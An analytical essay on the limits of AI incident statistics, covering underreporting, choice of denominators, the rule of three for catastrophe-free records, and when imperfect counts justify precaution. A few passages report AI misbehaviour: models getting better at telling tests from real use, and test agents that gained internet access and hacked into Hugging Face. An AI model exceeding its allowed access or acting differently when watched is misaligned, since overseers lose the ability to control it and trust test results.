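*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AI incidents fell by about 80% relative to use from 2023 to 2025. The same fall would have appeared with no change in safety if the share of incidents that were reported had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level. A drop that large is plausible because people edit the AI Incident Database by hand. To keep pace with the 25-fold growth in business spending, which the paper uses as one measure of use, the database would have needed about 3,700 incidents for 2025. Around the end of that year, its editors were adding about 36 records a month. Newspapers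 also cover scams less once they are familiar. Incidents drawn from news reports were therefore likely to fall relative to use whether or not AI became safer.

The OECD's conference presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. (The OECD has elsewhere described this share as falling.) A stable share means only that incidents and AI news grew at the same rate. If both tripled while use of AI grew tenfold, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 70%, but if use only doubled, they would have risen by 50%.

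For many harms, researchers do not agree on what to measure. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* lists several possible measures for deepfakes, none of which any registry records. They include the number of synthetic files, the number of people exposed to them and the number of situations in which a deepfake could do damage.

The third premise fails when ordinary use grows faster than risky use. From January 2024 to December 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold. Character AI, the largest platform for chatting with fictional characters, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that such platforms are popular with teenagers, who account for most of the high-profile suicides allegedly linked to chatbots. The researchers applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and acknowledge that this may hide differences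 between platforms and age groups.

A hypothetical example shows how an average can improve while the most exposed users become less safe:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users of general assistants (millions) | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents per million of these users | 1 | 1 |
| Users of companion apps (millions) | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per million of these users | 20 | 30 |
| Total incidents | 300 | 1,000 |
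| Incidents per million users overall | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The overall rate falls by 13% only because most of the new users chose general assistants, the safer product. General assistants are no safer than before, and companion apps have become 50% more dangerous.

To make the argument reliable, companies could draw random samples of real conversations each year, have outside reviewers grade them by a fixed standard, and publish the results separately by product and age group. The results would not depend on news coverage and would show whether the riskiest uses were improving. The reviewers would also have to grade severity, since a fall in the number of bad responses could hide a rise in the most harmful ones.

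### A clean record as evidence of low catastrophic risk

One argument is that AI risk must be low if AI has not caused a catastrophe, since about a billion people use it and it has had many opportunities to cause one. Underreporting weakens this argument less than it weakens others based on incident data. Most AI harms go unreported, but an event that killed thousands of people would be very hard to miss.

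Companies have used a milder version of this argument when deciding whether to release a model. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because of concerns about misuse. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a clean record can prove. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of disaster. The probability of seeing no disasters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

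(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a disaster, the upper bound is about 1% per trial.

By January 1986, for example, NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew, which puts an upper bound of about 12.5% on the risk of losing a crew per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that some managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000. To support that figure from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, and by the end of the programme NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

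Applying the rule to AI first requires deciding what counts as a trial. The figures below assume no recorded incidents in each case, and the numbers of models and conversations are hypothetical.

| Trial | Number without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| A year since ChatGPT's release | 4 | 53% per year |
| A release of a new frontier model | 60 | 5% per model |
| A conversation | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion per conversation |

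(The first bound uses the exact formula, because 3 ÷ *n* is too high when *n* is small.)

The bound for conversations is less reassuring than it looks because conversations are not independent trials. Millions of them may involve copies of one model with the same hidden flaw. If the flaw appears only on a certain kind of task, a trillion conversations about other things provide almost no information about it.

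If the risk of catastrophe were 3 in a trillion per conversation, a trillion conversations next year would lead to three catastrophes on average, and ten trillion would lead to 30. The rule of three therefore cannot exclude a catastrophe in the next period if that period has as much use as the whole record so far.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models and giving them new tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Years of safe use of weaker models are poor evidence about this danger. If only 50 of 1,000 clean trials involved a system capable of causing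 the catastrophe, the relevant upper bound is about 6%, not 0.3%.

A record without catastrophes is often some evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 41% if the annual risk is 20%, and 96% if it is 1%. After four such years, the analyst should lower the probability that the risk is 20% from 50% to about 30%.

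A clean record counts against a theory only if the theory predicted that something would have gone wrong by now. Many people who worry about catastrophe expect the danger to arrive with more capable systems. If they think the risk is close to zero until models reach a certain ability and 20% a year after that, they would expect four safe years before that point, so the record gives them no reason to change their minds. But they should be able to say which abilities they have in mind, so that a longer clean record could eventually count against their view.

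A better argument for low risk is based on what AI systems can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. They also warned that models were improving in relevant areas and had become better at telling tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Five months later, OpenAI's test agents gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. This was far from a catastrophe, but a count of catastrophes leaves out near misses like it.

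To conclude from a lack of recorded incidents that AI risk is low, analysts would need to know how often systems with dangerous abilities had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and how close they came. They would also need evidence that the next systems and their uses will be similar. For smaller harms, they would need to show that someone would have noticed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calls its earliest phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" because an empty record may reflect poor detection. The AI Incident Database had no automated-vehicle incidents in 57% of the months from July 2014 to February 2025, even though NHTSA's data show an average of at least 11 crashes a month from late 2021.

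### What incident counts can support

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible or refute a general claim, such as the idea that only the most powerful models are dangerous. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes many harms involving systems built for a single purpose. It concludes that policies which use computing power to predict harm miss a significant source of risk. Readers can accept that point without knowing how common these cases are, but they need to check that the cases happened, because incident databases include unproven allegations.

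Incident records can also establish a minimum number of cases, as pilots' reports did for altitude overshoots, if each record describes a separate, real event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. Its 1,331 incidents involving children therefore represent fewer than 1,331 different failures. The true number of affected children could still be far higher.

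Detailed records can show how a failure happened. Richards and colleagues describe a study by Macrae (2022) of the first crash in which an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from public reports on the crash, including organisational and cultural ones. He benefited from official investigations, which most AI incidents never receive.

Wei and Heim list uses for incident data that include preventing repeat failures, finding new risks, judging whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Good descriptions of individual cases are often enough to prevent a repeat or identify a new risk, but judging safeguards and pricing insurance usually require knowing how often failures occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that people seldom report the safeguards that hold. Ten recorded failures of a safeguard could therefore come from twenty attempts to get past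 it or from ten million.

Incident counts can be compared over time if the definition, the reporting rules and the effort put into finding cases stay the same. For example, the FAA counted nine months of runway incursions under its old definition in both years. Comparisons between databases are harder to defend because organisations define, classify and report incidents inconsistently, as Sidhu and colleagues found.

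### Whether imperfect counts justify precaution

Governments cannot always wait for good statistics. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Precaution can be justified even if incidents are not rising. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. A regulator facing harm on that scale can act without knowing whether it is more common than a year earlier. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 acted on test results, without waiting for an attack.

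Acting on incomplete evidence can make sense when the possible loss is large. A $10 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1%. A few well-documented near misses may be enough to persuade a regulator that the chance exceeds 1%.

Opponents can reply that this reasoning would justify almost any measure if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works and does no harm of its own. Restrictions based on raw counts can easily backfire. Waymo's crashes nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, but its crash rate per mile fell and stayed well below the rate for human drivers in the same areas. If a regulator had taken Waymo's cars off the road because of the rising count, and people had driven themselves instead, there would probably have been more crashes.

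Restrictions that tighten whenever reports increase would also give companies a reason to look less hard for their own failures.

How much evidence a measure needs depends on its cost and how easily a government can reverse it. Better incident reporting, which Dixon and Frase propose, is worth having even if their premise that incidents are becoming more frequent is wrong, because without it nobody can find out. Temporary limits on a product with a known and serious fault are also easy to defend. A permanent ban or an expensive requirement for a whole industry needs stronger evidence, including that the harm is common or severe enough to justify the cost and that the measure would reduce the harm.
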